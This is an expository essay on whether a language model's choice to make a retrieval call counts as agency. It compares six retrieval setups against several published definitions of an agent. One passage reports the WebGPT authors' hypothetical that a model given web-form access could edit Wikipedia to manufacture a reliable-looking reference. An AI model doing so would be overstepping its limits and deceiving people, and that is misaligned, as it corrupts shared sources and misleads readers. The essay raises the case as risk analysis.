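# Tool Calls and Agency: Does a Model's Decision to Retrieve Make It an Agent?

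## How a retrieval call works and who can trigger it

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. It computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, picks one, and repeats. Its information about the world dates from its training, so on its own it has no access to this morning's news or a company's personnel files. In retrieval, ordinary software fetches text from documents, a database or the web and adds it to the model's input, which the model can then use to write an answer.

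A person can trigger a retrieval call by pressing a search button, a programmer can write a search into the code that handles every question, or the model can produce the request itself. Developers often call a system "agentic" when its model produces the request. For example, *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "agentic retrieval" for an assistant whose model decides when to consult its documents. It is an open question whether so small a decision makes a system an agent, or brings it meaningfully closer to being one.

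As a working definition, agency is the capacity to choose and carry out actions toward a goal in light of circumstances. Autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without a person's involvement. The two can vary separately, although some writers treat the words as synonyms. A script that copies files every night may run for years without anyone's involvement, but it chooses nothing. An assistant that waits for a person's approval before each step may still choose many of its actions, even though it has very little autonomy.

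### One call, message by message

A language model cannot open a file or query a database. An ordinary program called the harness passes it text, runs the tools it requests and returns the results. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model, in equation form, as a language model plus a harness.

Suppose someone asks an office assistant of this kind, "When did Ana start work here?" The harness sends the model the question and a text description of each available tool. The description gives the tool's name (say, search_records), a sentence on its purpose, and the arguments it accepts, here a search phrase. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the company's interface inserts these descriptions into the system message, which holds the standing instructions for the conversation, and bills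 them as input.

The model now continues that text. It may answer straight away or write a tool call, which is a structured request with the tool's name and a value for each argument. Here the call names search_records and gives the phrase "Ana start date", but the search has not run yet. In the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request also includes an identifier, and the response includes a code that indicates to the harness why the model stopped writing.

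The harness reads the phrase from the request and searches the personnel database for it. It then sends the model a second, longer input containing the original question, the model's request and the result ("Ana, start date 3 March 2023"), which has the same identifier as the request. The second input repeats the first because the model carries nothing over from one input to the next. Anthropic's format puts the result in a message with the role "user", the same role as a person's questions. The model then writes that Ana started on 3 March 2023. If the database had been down, the harness would have returned an error message as text, and the model would have continued from that.

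Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a tool's description and its result, but not the code that produces the result. If a company replaced its search software with a clerk who typed in the same results, the model's input would be identical.

In early systems, the decision to search could be as small as the choice of one word. *LaMDA* (2022) describes a Google dialogue model that first wrote either "TS", for toolset, or "User". The software sent the rest of the text to a calculator, a translator and a search system after "TS", or to the person after "User". The model produced this first word through the same computation as every other word. It wrote its queries using only what it had learned in training, without hand-written rules.

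The harness also determines which of the model's words have any effect, because it acts only on commands that people have prepared. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to browse the web using a short list of text commands for searching for a phrase, following a link, scrolling, quoting a passage and stopping. If the model wrote anything else, the software ignored it, except to count it toward the maximum number of actions.

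A developer can change who triggers a retrieval call without changing the model. By default, OpenAI's interface lets the model call no tool, one tool or several, but the developer can use a setting to require at least one call, force a call to a particular tool, or forbid calls. When the developer forces a search, the developer decides that it will happen, and the model still writes the search phrase. A forced call has the same form as one the model could have declined to make, so a record of tool calls does not by itself show who triggered them.

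### Six cases and one question about parental leave

"Has the parental leave policy changed since Ana was hired?" is harder to answer than a question about her start date alone. Suppose the company issued one version of the policy in January 2022 and another in July 2024, which raised paid leave from twelve weeks to sixteen. Answering requires finding Ana's start date first, and then the policy versions issued after it.

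In Case A, a personnel officer types the question and presses the search button, which triggers one search, and the model writes an answer from the results. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*, users could from the start either click a search icon or let ChatGPT decide whether to search. Even when a person presses the button, the product may rewrite the query. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search* gives the example of a request for nearby restaurants, which the product may rewrite as "good vegan restaurants San Francisco" using stored facts about the user. For the leave question, one search probably finds the current policy, but the officer has to notice that the hire date is missing and search again, so the officer does the planning.

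Case B removes the person from the trigger: code runs one search for every question. This is the standard form of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of up to 100 words, and a neural network turned each passage *z* into a list of numbers, **d**(*z*). A second network turns the question *x* into a list **q**(*x*) of the same length. The larger the inner product of the two lists, the more weight the passage gets:

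$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^{\top}\mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

The software takes the *K* passages with the highest weight (five or ten during training), joins each one to the question, and has a language model compute how probable an answer *y* is given that pair. In the simpler of the paper's two versions, the probability of the answer is the weighted sum

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}K} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

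The formula has no term for a decision to retrieve. It sums over *K* passages for every question. Lewis and colleagues trained the question network along with the language model, so the system could learn which passages to fetch, but not whether to fetch any. Even so, on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system gave exactly the expected answer 44.5% of the time, against 34.5% for a much larger model that answered without retrieving any passages.

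Case B uses the leave question itself as the query. Passages about parental leave lie closest to it, and Ana's personnel record, which does not mention leave, may well fall outside the top ten. The same code would also run a search if the user wrote "Thanks, that's all." A programmer who foresaw questions of this type could do better with a fixed pipeline, a sequence of steps set in code beforehand, that fetches the hire date and then selects the policy versions issued after it. That pipeline would answer correctly every time without the model choosing anything, so a correct answer is poor evidence of whether the model or the programmer chose what to retrieve.

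In a variant of Case B, a model writes the query but the code triggers the search. Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021), in *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, trained one model to turn a conversation into a search phrase, sent the phrase to a search engine as a fixed step, and had a second model write the reply from the results. The training data came from conversations between pairs of people, one of whom had a search engine and could choose whether to use it. The people with that choice searched on about 85% of their turns, but the system that took over their role learned only what to search for, because the code always ran the search.

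In Case C, the model may make one search or none. Liu and colleagues' college-applications assistant shows the change from Case B, since its model calls for retrieval only when a question needs it. With OpenAI's settings, a developer can enforce the limit by allowing at most one call and then withholding the tool from the next input. The leave question is hard for Case C. If the model uses its search on the hire date, it has no policy to compare with that date. If it searches for the policy's version history, it can report that the policy changed in July 2024 and that this matters to anyone who joined earlier, which is a decent answer but not quite the one the officer wanted.

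Case D is a tool loop, in which the model receives each result and then chooses the next call or stops. It searches for Ana's hire date, gets "3 March 2023", searches for leave policies issued after March 2023, finds the July 2024 version, perhaps fetches the older version for comparison, and writes the answer. The second query contains a date that was not in the question. *LaMDA* gives a real example. The model's draft reply claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. The model wrote two queries about the pair, found nothing to support the claim, and replaced it with a sourced remark about her training in Japanese flower arrangement. The developers capped such sequences at four queries. Today the loop can also run on the provider's side. Anthropic's servers, for example, may carry out several searches within a single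 request, up to a limit, before returning anything to the developer's program.

In Case E the model delegates searches to subagents, which are model instances that each do part of a task for another model. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes an arrangement in which a central model splits a task among worker models and combines their results. One subagent could search the personnel records and another the policy archive. Because the archive search depends on the hire date, the central model must either wait for the date or request the full version history and compare it with the date itself.

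In Case F, a run starts without a new request, for example because a file in the policy folder has changed. Its standing goal is to tell the personnel office which staff a change affects. When the July 2024 version arrives, the system compares it with the old one, searches the staff records and lists Ana among the people whose entitlement has grown, although nobody asked about her. Somebody set this up and wrote down the goal, perhaps a year earlier. Case F departs from Anthropic's account of agents, in which they begin with a human user's command or a discussion with the user.

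| Case | What sets a search going | Who writes the query | Who decides whether another search follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A person | The person, or software that rewrites the person's words | The person |
| B | Code, for every question | Nobody (the question serves as the query), or a model in a fixed step | Nobody: the code allows one |
| C | The model's output | The model | Nobody: the limit is one |
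| D | The model's output, each time | The model | The model, up to a cap |
| E | A subagent's output, after another model has assigned the task | The subagent | The subagent for its part, the central model for the whole |
| F | A schedule or an event starts the run; any of the mechanisms in B to E can start the searches within it | Depends on the mechanism | Depends on the mechanism |

The models' share of the choices grows from case A to case E. Case F instead changes what starts the work, and it can involve very little choice by a model. The folder watcher could run a fixed pipeline from start to finish, which would give it considerable autonomy but almost no agency.

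### From research to ordinary software

These arrangements took about three years to get from research papers to commercial interfaces. RAG appeared in May 2020. Models that wrote search queries followed in 2021, and in December of that year WebGPT chose its own searches and decided when to stop. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to decide which tools to call, when, and with what arguments, from only a handful of demonstrations per tool. OpenAI released function calling on 13 June 2023. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about language models, described it that day, and his description still holds. The model returns a structured description of a call if it determines that one is needed, and the developer's code executes the call and passes back the result.

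By 2026 the choice to search has become a default in consumer products. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and people can use the feature without signing in. Mistral, a French developer, turns on web search in every new conversation with its assistant, which then searches "when needed", according to Mistral's *Browse the web with Le Chat*. Search loops are nearly as common. OpenAI's *Web search* advises developers to use a quick lookup for a single fact. For a question that needs several sources, it recommends a reasoning model, which can refine its searches as it reads. If choosing to search is enough for agency, then agents are already routine in software that people can use for free, and calling a system an agent tells us less about it than people who use the word tend to assume.

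### What "meaningful step" can mean

People who say that a model takes a meaningful step toward agency when it chooses to retrieve may be making any of three claims, and each needs a different kind of support.

One claim is that the choice crosses a threshold, so that a system in Case C is an agent, or has some ingredient of agency, while neither is true of a system in Case B. Supporting this claim requires defining agency and showing that the mechanics match the definition. Another claim is that knowing a model triggers its own searches should help an observer predict its other behaviour, such as whether it will keep trying after a failed search or how it will use a tool that sends email. Only observing such systems can settle that. A person can also mean that oversight should change, and that whoever is responsible for the system should keep fuller records, narrow its permissions or approve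 some calls in advance.

In the WebGPT paper, Nakano and colleagues judged the risk from side effects very low because their model could only send queries to a search engine and follow existing links. They observed that with access to web forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to manufacture a reliable-looking reference. The model would have chosen its own actions in both cases, so the difference in risk came from what its tools could reach. They added that the burden of proof should be heavier for giving more capable models web access. This was a reasoned judgement about one system in 2021, not an experiment, but it counts against the view that the choice to search calls for oversight in itself.

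The case for agency is easiest to examine as an argument with five premises:

1. Looking something up is an action.
2. The model chooses to do it.
3. The choice responds to what the model lacks.
4. The choice is the model's own.
5. A choice of this kind counts toward agency even if the model makes it only once and has not set its own goals.

Together they imply that a model which decides to retrieve has at least a minimal form of agency. Case C is the natural test because it includes that decision but no loop or standing goal.

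The way a call works raises doubts about every premise. The model only writes text and the harness does the searching, so it is unclear whose action the lookup is, although a manager who orders a file by memo also only writes text. The model has no choice in Cases A and B, or in any call that a developer has forced. Where it does have a choice, it might search whenever a question contains the word "latest", even if it could have answered unaided, and would then be responding to the wording rather than to a gap in its knowledge. The decision may also not be entirely the model's own, since OpenAI advises developers to spell out in the system message when the model should and should not use each function. And a critic can accept that the model acts, chooses, responds to a gap and owns its decision, yet still hold that agency begins only when one result shapes the next step, as in Case D, or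 only when a system sets its own goals, which not even Case F requires.

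## What the main definitions of an agent say about each case

People were arguing about what makes a program an agent long before language models could search. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) credits the psychologist Albert Bandura with popularising the adjective "agentic", which he applied in 1986 to people's capacity to direct their own behaviour. According to the same paper, AI researchers already understood well what agency in a system involves by the time the word reached their field in the 2020s. But in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a 1999 textbook, Wooldridge reported general agreement that autonomy was central to being an agent, and little agreement on anything else. He thought that without some definition the word "agent" might lose all meaning, as "user friendly" had.

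In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) suspected that each definition grew out of the examples its author had in mind. It therefore helps to ask what each author wanted to exclude, and then to test the definition on a system the author may never have considered, such as the office assistant that answers the question about Ana's leave.

### Sensing and acting

The broadest definition comes from a textbook chapter, *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), which defines an agent as anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on it through effectors, such as hands or motors. For software, a later edition counts keystrokes, file contents and network packets as sensory input, and displaying text, writing files and sending packets as action.

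All six cases meet this definition, and so does a chatbot that cannot search, since it receives keystrokes and displays text. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that if the environment is whatever supplies a program's input and takes its output, every program is an agent.

Russell and Norvig called the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems" and were not trying to exclude anything with it. They treated a clock as a degenerate agent because it perceives nothing. In the later edition, they say that one could view a pocket calculator as choosing to display "4" after someone types "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator.

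Used this way, the definition separates some of the cases. Thinking of Case B as choosing to search explains nothing, because its code searches for every question. To predict what the system in Case C will do, an observer has to work out which features of a question lead the model to search, and it is natural to describe the model as choosing between two actions.

Russell and Norvig measured autonomy separately, counting a system as autonomous "to the extent that its behavior is determined by its own experience" rather than by knowledge its designer built in. Suppose a clockmaker knew that a customer would fly to Australia on a certain date and built in a six-hour adjustment for that day. The clock would show the right time, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the clockmaker. The fixed pipeline that looks up Ana's hire date and then selects later policy versions is like this clock.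 Russell and Norvig noted that "autonomous" had also come to mean something like free of a person's immediate control. A folder watcher that runs unattended for a year is highly autonomous in that sense, but it has very little autonomy under their definition.

### Agents and ordinary programs

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would exclude ordinary programs. They define an autonomous agent as a system that belongs to an environment and senses it. The system also acts there "over time" to further an agenda of its own, and its actions influence its later input. A designer may supply the agenda, so the system does not have to invent its own goals.

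Franklin and Graesser's main example of a non-agent is a payroll program. One could say that it senses the world through its input and acts on it through its output, but its output does not normally affect what it receives later. It also "runs once and then goes into a coma, waiting to be called again." Franklin and Graesser thought that one or both of these failings ruled out most ordinary programs. A spell checker attached to a word processor is typically not an agent for the same reasons, but one that watches a person type and corrects errors on the fly might well be. Thermostats and bacteria also count as agents under their definition. They accepted such oddities as a risk of proposing any definition.

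The two conditions that matter most here are feedback, meaning that what the system does affects what it senses next, and duration, meaning that it keeps going. Cases A and B meet neither, because the software waits for a question, answers it and stops, and its answer does not shape the next question. The search in Case B does return particular passages, but only because the code has forwarded the user's own words.

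Case C meets the feedback condition in a small way, since the search phrase the model writes determines which passages it reads next. It fails the duration condition because, like the payroll program, the system stops after one search and one answer until someone calls it again.

Case D fits much better, because every result comes from a query the model wrote and may lead it to write another. Franklin and Graesser observed that a software agent, once invoked, typically runs until it decides not to, which nearly describes a tool loop. But the loop also goes dormant once it has answered, perhaps twenty seconds after it started, and the definition does not specify how long "over time" must be.

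For Case E, Franklin and Graesser distinguished subroutines, which need not be agents, from subagents, which are. Their example was Sumpy, a program that maintained a file system. Its parts wandered through the files, compressed them, backed them up and put the program to sleep when the computer was busy. Each part could sense and act for itself, ran continuously and had its own simple agenda, so each was an agent inside a larger one. By the same reasoning, a worker model that runs its own series of searches is a subagent for as long as it runs, but a worker that only summarises text it receives is a subroutine.

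Case F may meet the duration requirement but not the feedback requirement. A folder watcher can run for years, like the spell checker that watches someone type. But the spell checker changes the text it goes on reading, while the watcher sends a list of names to the personnel office and doesn't change the policy folder. The watcher therefore doesn't meet the definition if it only starts a fixed pipeline, but it does if each change in the folder starts a loop like the one in Case D.

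Wooldridge defines an agent as a computer system, placed in some environment, that can act there autonomously to meet its design objectives. This definition is loose enough to include thermostats and xbiff, a small program that watched a user's incoming email and changed an icon when there was something unread. His contrast between agents and objects is more demanding, because it depends on who decides whether an action is carried out. In programming, an object is a unit of software that holds some data and offers operations, called methods, on that data. Once a programmer has made a method available to other objects, they can invoke it at any time, and the object that owns it cannot refuse. An agent that receives a request can decide whether to carry it out.

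The search tool is an object in all six cases, since it runs whenever something calls it, but the model's position varies. In Case B, the code decides that a search will happen. In Case C, the model receives the user's question and decides whether to search, and Wooldridge requires an agent to have this kind of control over requests it receives. If the developer forces the call, the same model is in the position of an object.

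Case C passes this test easily, but the result has limited significance for two reasons. First, Wooldridge allowed that a programmer could give an object a stronger kind of autonomy by writing a method that decides whether to execute. A line of code that skips the search for any message under four words would do this. Second, he was thinking of systems whose parts belong to different organisations, where one agent might refuse another's request because the action was against its interests. A model that does not search after "Thanks, that's all" is not refusing for that reason.

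Wooldridge's mathematics also treats Case C generously. He modelled an agent as a function from sequences of environment states to actions,

$$\text{action}: S^{*} \to A,$$

where *S* is the set of states the environment can be in, *S*\* is the set of sequences of those states, and *A* is the set of available actions. A purely reactive agent needs only the present state, so its function is $S \to A$. The decision to search in Case C can take this simpler form, because the model makes it once, on the basis of the input in front of it. The second query in Case D depends on the question and on the first result, so it needs the longer history. Since a thermostat is purely reactive and still an agent for Wooldridge, this difference between the cases concerns their use of history and does not disqualify Case C.

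His verdict on Case E is mixed. He thought that the parts of a system built by one team could be assumed to share a common goal, so objects would usually suffice. A subagent that starts work whenever the central model calls it resembles an object when called, but it then makes its own decisions about searching. The folder watcher in Case F qualifies as an agent for the same reason as xbiff, even if it uses no language model.

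Wooldridge's examples of what agents could do included a program that searches the internet on someone's behalf, combines information from several sources, and has to cope when one is unavailable. This example matches Case D and predates *WebGPT* by more than twenty years.

### The builders' loop

Companies that sell language models have their own definitions of an agent, mostly meant to help developers decide what to build. Anthropic calls a system a workflow if models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and an agent if models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". It calls both "agentic systems", so in its terms a fixed pipeline can be agentic without being an agent. Anthropic makes the distinction to steer developers away from needless complexity. It warns that agentic systems often cost more and respond more slowly, and that a single model call with retrieval is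 enough for many applications.

That last arrangement covers Case B. Case C matches what Anthropic calls the augmented LLM (large language model), a model that can write its own search queries and select tools. Anthropic presents it as the building block for both workflows and agents. Case C also looks very much like a workflow Anthropic calls routing, in which a model sorts incoming requests and sends each down a different path, for example to a refund process or to technical support. In Case C, the two paths are searching and answering directly. Anthropic's agents, by contrast, are typically models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop", which is Case D.

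Case E fits the scheme badly. Anthropic classes a central model that delegates to workers as a workflow, even though the central model works out the subtasks from the input. In another workflow on its list, one model produces a result and a second evaluates it, and in a search task the evaluator decides whether more searches are worthwhile. In both workflows, a model directs much of the process and only the division of roles is fixed, so the line between following a path and directing one's own process is less sharp than the two definitions suggest.

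OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf." Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI uses "workflow" for any sequence of steps that a user's goal requires, so an agent carries out a workflow. The guide excludes applications in which a model does not control that sequence, such as simple chatbots, single-turn models and sentiment classifiers. An agent should recognise when the work is complete, correct its actions if necessary, and hand control back to the user if it fails. The guide calls the loop in which an agent runs "central to the functioning of an agent."

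Under this description, Cases A and B are not agents, but Case D is. Case E also qualifies, since OpenAI describes a manager agent that uses other agents as tools. Case F qualifies if a model controls the run, because a system can act on someone's behalf without a new request each time.

Case C is unclear. The model chooses whether to search, but the code stops it after one search whether or not the work is complete. OpenAI's sample code gives the name "Weather agent" to a model whose only tool fetches the weather. OpenAI's software runs this model in a loop, so it could check the weather in several cities, but most questions would need only one call. Another sample run uses a question about the capital of the United States, which requires no tool. The code therefore uses "agent" to mean a model that a developer has supplied with instructions and tools. OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide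 to working with agents* uses a stricter wording, in which agents "adapt mid-task based on information they encounter". A system that has to stop after one search has little opportunity to do that.

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, complained about OpenAI's shifting use of the term and settled on this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He had once collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter, which a language model sorted into 13 groups. The loop means that tool results go back to the model, and the goal means that the loop has a stopping condition. He considered adding that a user sets the goal but decided against it, because another model may set it in systems with subagents.

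Willison wanted to exclude the looser business use of "agent" to mean a replacement for a staff member. He regarded such replacements as science fiction because software cannot be accountable for what it does. Under his definition, Cases A, B and C are not agents because they have no loop. Case D is an agent, as is each model in Case E that runs its own loop. Case F is an agent when the event starts a loop.

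### When one optional call is enough

A few people use a less demanding definition. In *That's Not Agentic*, a post for the AI-assisted programming company Tessl, Baker (2026) argues that having agency is what makes something an agent, and that a model shows agency when it makes material decisions about its own process, such as deciding to use a tool. Her smallest example is a program that summarises customer feedback. One call to a model extracts the main themes, code keeps the first three, and a second call produces a summary and may also request that a note about the customer's taste be saved. Baker thinks it is fair to call this an agentic system because the model determines whether the note gets saved. In a version without that tool, she argues, the model supplies content but has no influence on the process.

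Baker's example involves even less than Case C, since the result of the tool call never returns to the model. The call also saves a record, which a search does not do. The post's closing summary sets a higher bar, describing an agent as a loop in which a model is "highly empowered to use tools", so Baker may think that one optional call makes a system agentic but is not enough to make it an agent.

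A more influential version of the same idea comes from LangChain, whose software many developers use to build applications around language models. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) quotes LangChain's definition, which calls a system an agent if a language model determines its control flow, the order in which a program's steps run. In Case C, the model's output determines whether a search step runs, so the system meets this definition.

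The argument for the low bar is simple and fairly good. Between Cases B and C, a decision moves from the programmer to the model, so the reason a search happened now lies with the model rather than the programmer. The argument's weakness is that it also applies to routing. A program that uses a model to sort support emails into two folders, each with its own processing steps, would be an agent too. Few people who distinguish agents from other software would accept that, although someone who takes Baker's contrast between content and process seriously could.

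### Measuring several properties separately

Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents* that the field still had no standard definition. One 2026 textbook they cite defines agents as intelligent software entities that perceive, make decisions and optimise networks, while a research article from the same year describes them as autonomous systems that complete specific tasks and communicate with other agents. They note that people use "agent" for a system that calls tools, one that pursues an objective over many steps, and one that adapts over time, though these require different tests to evaluate.

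One survey is organised around five dimensions of what it calls agenticness: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence (roughly, keeping memory and intent consistent over time). The dimensions come from an earlier paper by Bent, which applied them only to systems that already met three minimum requirements. The system must change its environment in a lasting way, pursue goals through several steps of planning and action, and keep a record of its surroundings between interactions.

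Those requirements are stricter than the builders' definitions. A model that searches the personnel records twenty times and writes an excellent answer has not changed the records, and it may remember nothing when it gets the next question, so Case D fails on a literal reading. A robot vacuum cleaner passes because it removes dirt, returns to its charging station and stores a map. Bent calls models with tool access "a significant edge case" that depends on the details of each implementation. On memory, Willison argues that the loop already has a basic form of it, since the earlier steps stay in the conversation, and that developers can provide long-term memory through additional tools.

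Placing a system on a dimension requires a measurement, and Lassiter and Bent collect many. For tool use, they report an index by AlShikh and colleagues:

$$\text{TDI} = \frac{\text{sum of tool-use scores}}{\text{number of opportunities to use a tool}}$$

The best use of a tool scores 1, ignoring a better tool scores −0.5, and misuse scores −1. A system that makes the best use of a tool in seven of ten opportunities, ignores a better tool in two and misuses a tool in one has an index of (7 − 1 − 1)/10, or 0.5. The index measures skill but gives little information about who made the choice. If all ten questions needed the same search, the code in Case B could score as well as a model that had chosen to search each time.

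### The verdicts side by side

| Definition | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig: senses and acts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser: acts over time and affects its later input | No | No | No, but has some feedback | Yes, while it runs | Yes, including subagents that run their own searches | Only with a loop inside |
| Wooldridge: decides whether to act on a request | No | No | Yes | Yes | Central model yes, subagents partly | Yes, like xbiff |
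| Anthropic: model directs its own process | No | No | No, a building block | Yes | Listed as a workflow | Only with a loop inside |
| OpenAI: independently accomplishes tasks | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | If a model controls the run |
| Willison: tools in a loop to achieve a goal | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, where models run loops | Only with a loop inside |
| Baker's "agentic system": model makes some decisions about the process | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | If a model makes such a decision |
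| Bent's minimum requirements | No | No | No | No, if it only reads | No, if it only reads | If it plans, keeps records and changes something |

Cases A and B count as agents only under Russell and Norvig's definition, and Case D fails only Bent's requirements. The eight definitions split three to four on Case C, with one unclear. Many of the answers for Cases E and F are conditional, mostly on what runs inside them. For example, Case F is an agent under nearly every definition if it contains a tool loop, but under almost none if it contains a fixed pipeline. Case C has no such missing detail. People can agree that the model decides whether to make its one allowed search, and that the system then answers and stops, but still disagree about whether it is an agent.

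The definitions disagree about Case C because Wooldridge and Baker look at who makes a decision, which here is the model, while Anthropic, Willison, and Franklin and Graesser look at what happens afterwards. Very little happens after the decision in Case C. None of these definitions requires a system to set its own goals, so even the strict ones require less than many people mean by agency.

### Threshold or degree

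The best argument for a single threshold is that it lets people understand one another. Willison points out that jargon is useful only if speakers can be confident that they share its meaning. When a developer tells him about an agent, he now assumes that it runs tools in a loop, so he can ask sensible questions about the tools and the stopping condition. Confusion also hinders users. Lassiter and Bent report a study by Shome and colleagues in which people hesitated to give agents instructions because they did not know how far the systems might go in carrying them out.

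The loop is also a reasonable place to draw the line, because a second search lets the system use an earlier result, such as Ana's hire date, in a new query. Raising the limit from two searches to four or forty makes a system more capable but adds no comparable new ability. Anthropic also gives a practical reason, that agents suit problems where the number of steps is unpredictable.

People who treat agency as a matter of degree can reply that the label hides most of what matters. Under Willison's definition, a loop that makes at most two searches is an agent, and so is a loop that can send email and make payments for a week. Yet the two-search loop has far more in common with Case C, which does not count as an agent. Bent concedes a similar problem with her own minimum requirements, since small details may mean that only one of two similarly designed systems meets them. Franklin and Graesser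 thought that real-world concepts always have fuzzy categories, and they proposed their definition knowing it would fail in borderline cases.

Measuring agency by degrees need not yield a single ranking. Bent's qualitative ratings, which she describes as illustrative, place the vacuum cleaner at an intermediate level for autonomy and temporal coherence but at the lowest level for goals. There is no agreed way to decide whether it is more or less of an agent than a model that plans searches well but retains nothing afterwards. Adding the dimensions together would make the comparison less reliable, because a folder watcher could get a high total mainly by running unattended.

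For someone choosing software, the threshold is probably more useful, and the loop is the best candidate for it. But this threshold is a convention about how to use the word "agent." Willison says that people have agency because they can form their own goals and take responsibility for what they do, and that AI agents can do neither. Bent chose the word "agenticness" to avoid claims about agency. The builders' rejection of Case C is therefore weak evidence that choosing to search contributes nothing to agency, and their acceptance of Case D is weak evidence that a loop supplies it.

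Asking whether a system has taken a step toward agency assumes that agency either comes in degrees or has several parts that a system can acquire one at a time. Bent describes a framework by Shavit and colleagues that has four dimensions: the complexity of the goal, the complexity of the environment, adaptability, and independent execution. For the leave question, the goal and the environment are the same in Cases B and C, and the user starts both systems and reads both answers. The main difference is a small one in adaptability, because the model in Case C can skip a useless search and choose its own search phrase. The model in Case D is more adaptable still, since it can try Ana's surname if a search for "Ana" finds nothing.

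## Whether looking something up is an action

Every definition of an agent requires it to act, so the argument for agency fails at its first premise if a lookup is not an action. The simple case against the premise is that a lookup doesn't change the data it reads. Ana's start date is recorded as 3 March 2023 in the personnel database both before and after the assistant searches for it, and only the text in the model's input changes. An email, by contrast, leaves a message in somebody's inbox, and the sender may be unable to take it back. On this view, a lookup is a kind of sensing, like seeing or hearing, and an agent has to do more than sense.

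### The efficacy scale

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose a scale that reflects something close to this view. One of their four dimensions of AI agents is efficacy, the ability to causally affect an environment. A system's score depends on how much it can change its environment and how much that environment matters to people. In a simulated environment, such as a board game, people can often undo what the system does. In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through people who read its output and act on it. In a physical environment, it can move or change objects itself.

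| Causal impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A system that can only observe scores 0 in every environment. Software that reads the instruments in a power station would score 0, while software with full control of the station would score 5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also hold that an entity must be able to influence an environment to be an agent, so in their view a system that can only observe is not one.

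The office assistant as a whole would score above zero because it answers people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5, as a chatbot without tools, a 2 because its answers can influence what people think and decide. The assistant would probably get the same score for the same reason, and a read-only search tool would not raise it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do credit outside knowledge on a different dimension, arguing that a system that can update its picture of the world may be able to pursue more complex goals than one that relies on its training alone.

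The scale also helps with the worry that the model only writes text while the harness does the searching. In a mediated environment, a system can score as high as 4 even though a person must carry out everything it proposes. If influence through a person who might refuse counts, then so should influence through a program that runs each valid request. The harness is therefore a poor reason to deny that the model acts. A better reason is that the search leaves the database unchanged, whoever runs it.

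### What a query controls

As one way to measure a system's impact, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest empowerment, a quantity they take from Klyubin and colleagues (2005). It is the capacity of an agent to influence its own future sensory inputs through its actions. In the language of information theory, it is the capacity of a channel that runs from actions to later inputs:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S)$$

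Here *A* is the action, *S* is the later input, and *I*(*A*; *S*) is the information, in bits, that each gives about the other. The maximum is taken over every way *p*(*a*) of choosing among the available actions, so the formula measures how much control the system could have, whether or not it uses that control.

Suppose a model receives a new headline every minute, regardless of what it writes. Its output gives no information about the next headline, so its empowerment is zero. Suppose instead that the model can send any of eight queries to an archive, and each one returns a different passage. Its empowerment is then log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the archive breaks down and returns the same error for every query, the model's empowerment falls back to zero.

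Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a scale from 0 to 1, so one would have to divide the bits by some maximum. Any value above 0 and below 0.33 indicates constrained impact. They say that empowerment approaches zero for observation-only agents because such agents cannot modify their environment. That is true of the model with the headlines, but it does not follow for the model with the archive, because that model's query determines which passage it reads next even though it cannot modify the archive. A search tool therefore scores zero under their description of observation but more than zero under the measure they recommend.

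Counting the model's input as part of its environment would remove the conflict, because a search changes that input. "Observation only" would then apply to passive feeds but not searches, which seems the more natural use of the phrase. This change would also bring the scale closer to Franklin and Graesser's requirement that an agent's actions affect what it senses later.

But empowerment is a poor test of whether the model has chosen to retrieve. If a developer's code forces the search and the model picks one of the eight queries, empowerment is still 3 bits, because the model's control comes from writing the query. Empowerment also doesn't reliably measure effects on the world. The optional call to save a note in Baker's feedback program has a more lasting effect than a search, but it gives the model no influence over its later input.

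### Acting in order to know

Cognitive scientists Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, call an action pragmatic if its primary function is to bring someone physically closer to a goal, and epistemic if its primary function is to improve the person's thinking. An epistemic action reduces how much they have to remember, how many mental steps they need, or how likely they are to make a mistake. Examples of epistemic actions include leaving a key in a shoe as a reminder and scouting unfamiliar ground before deciding where to camp.

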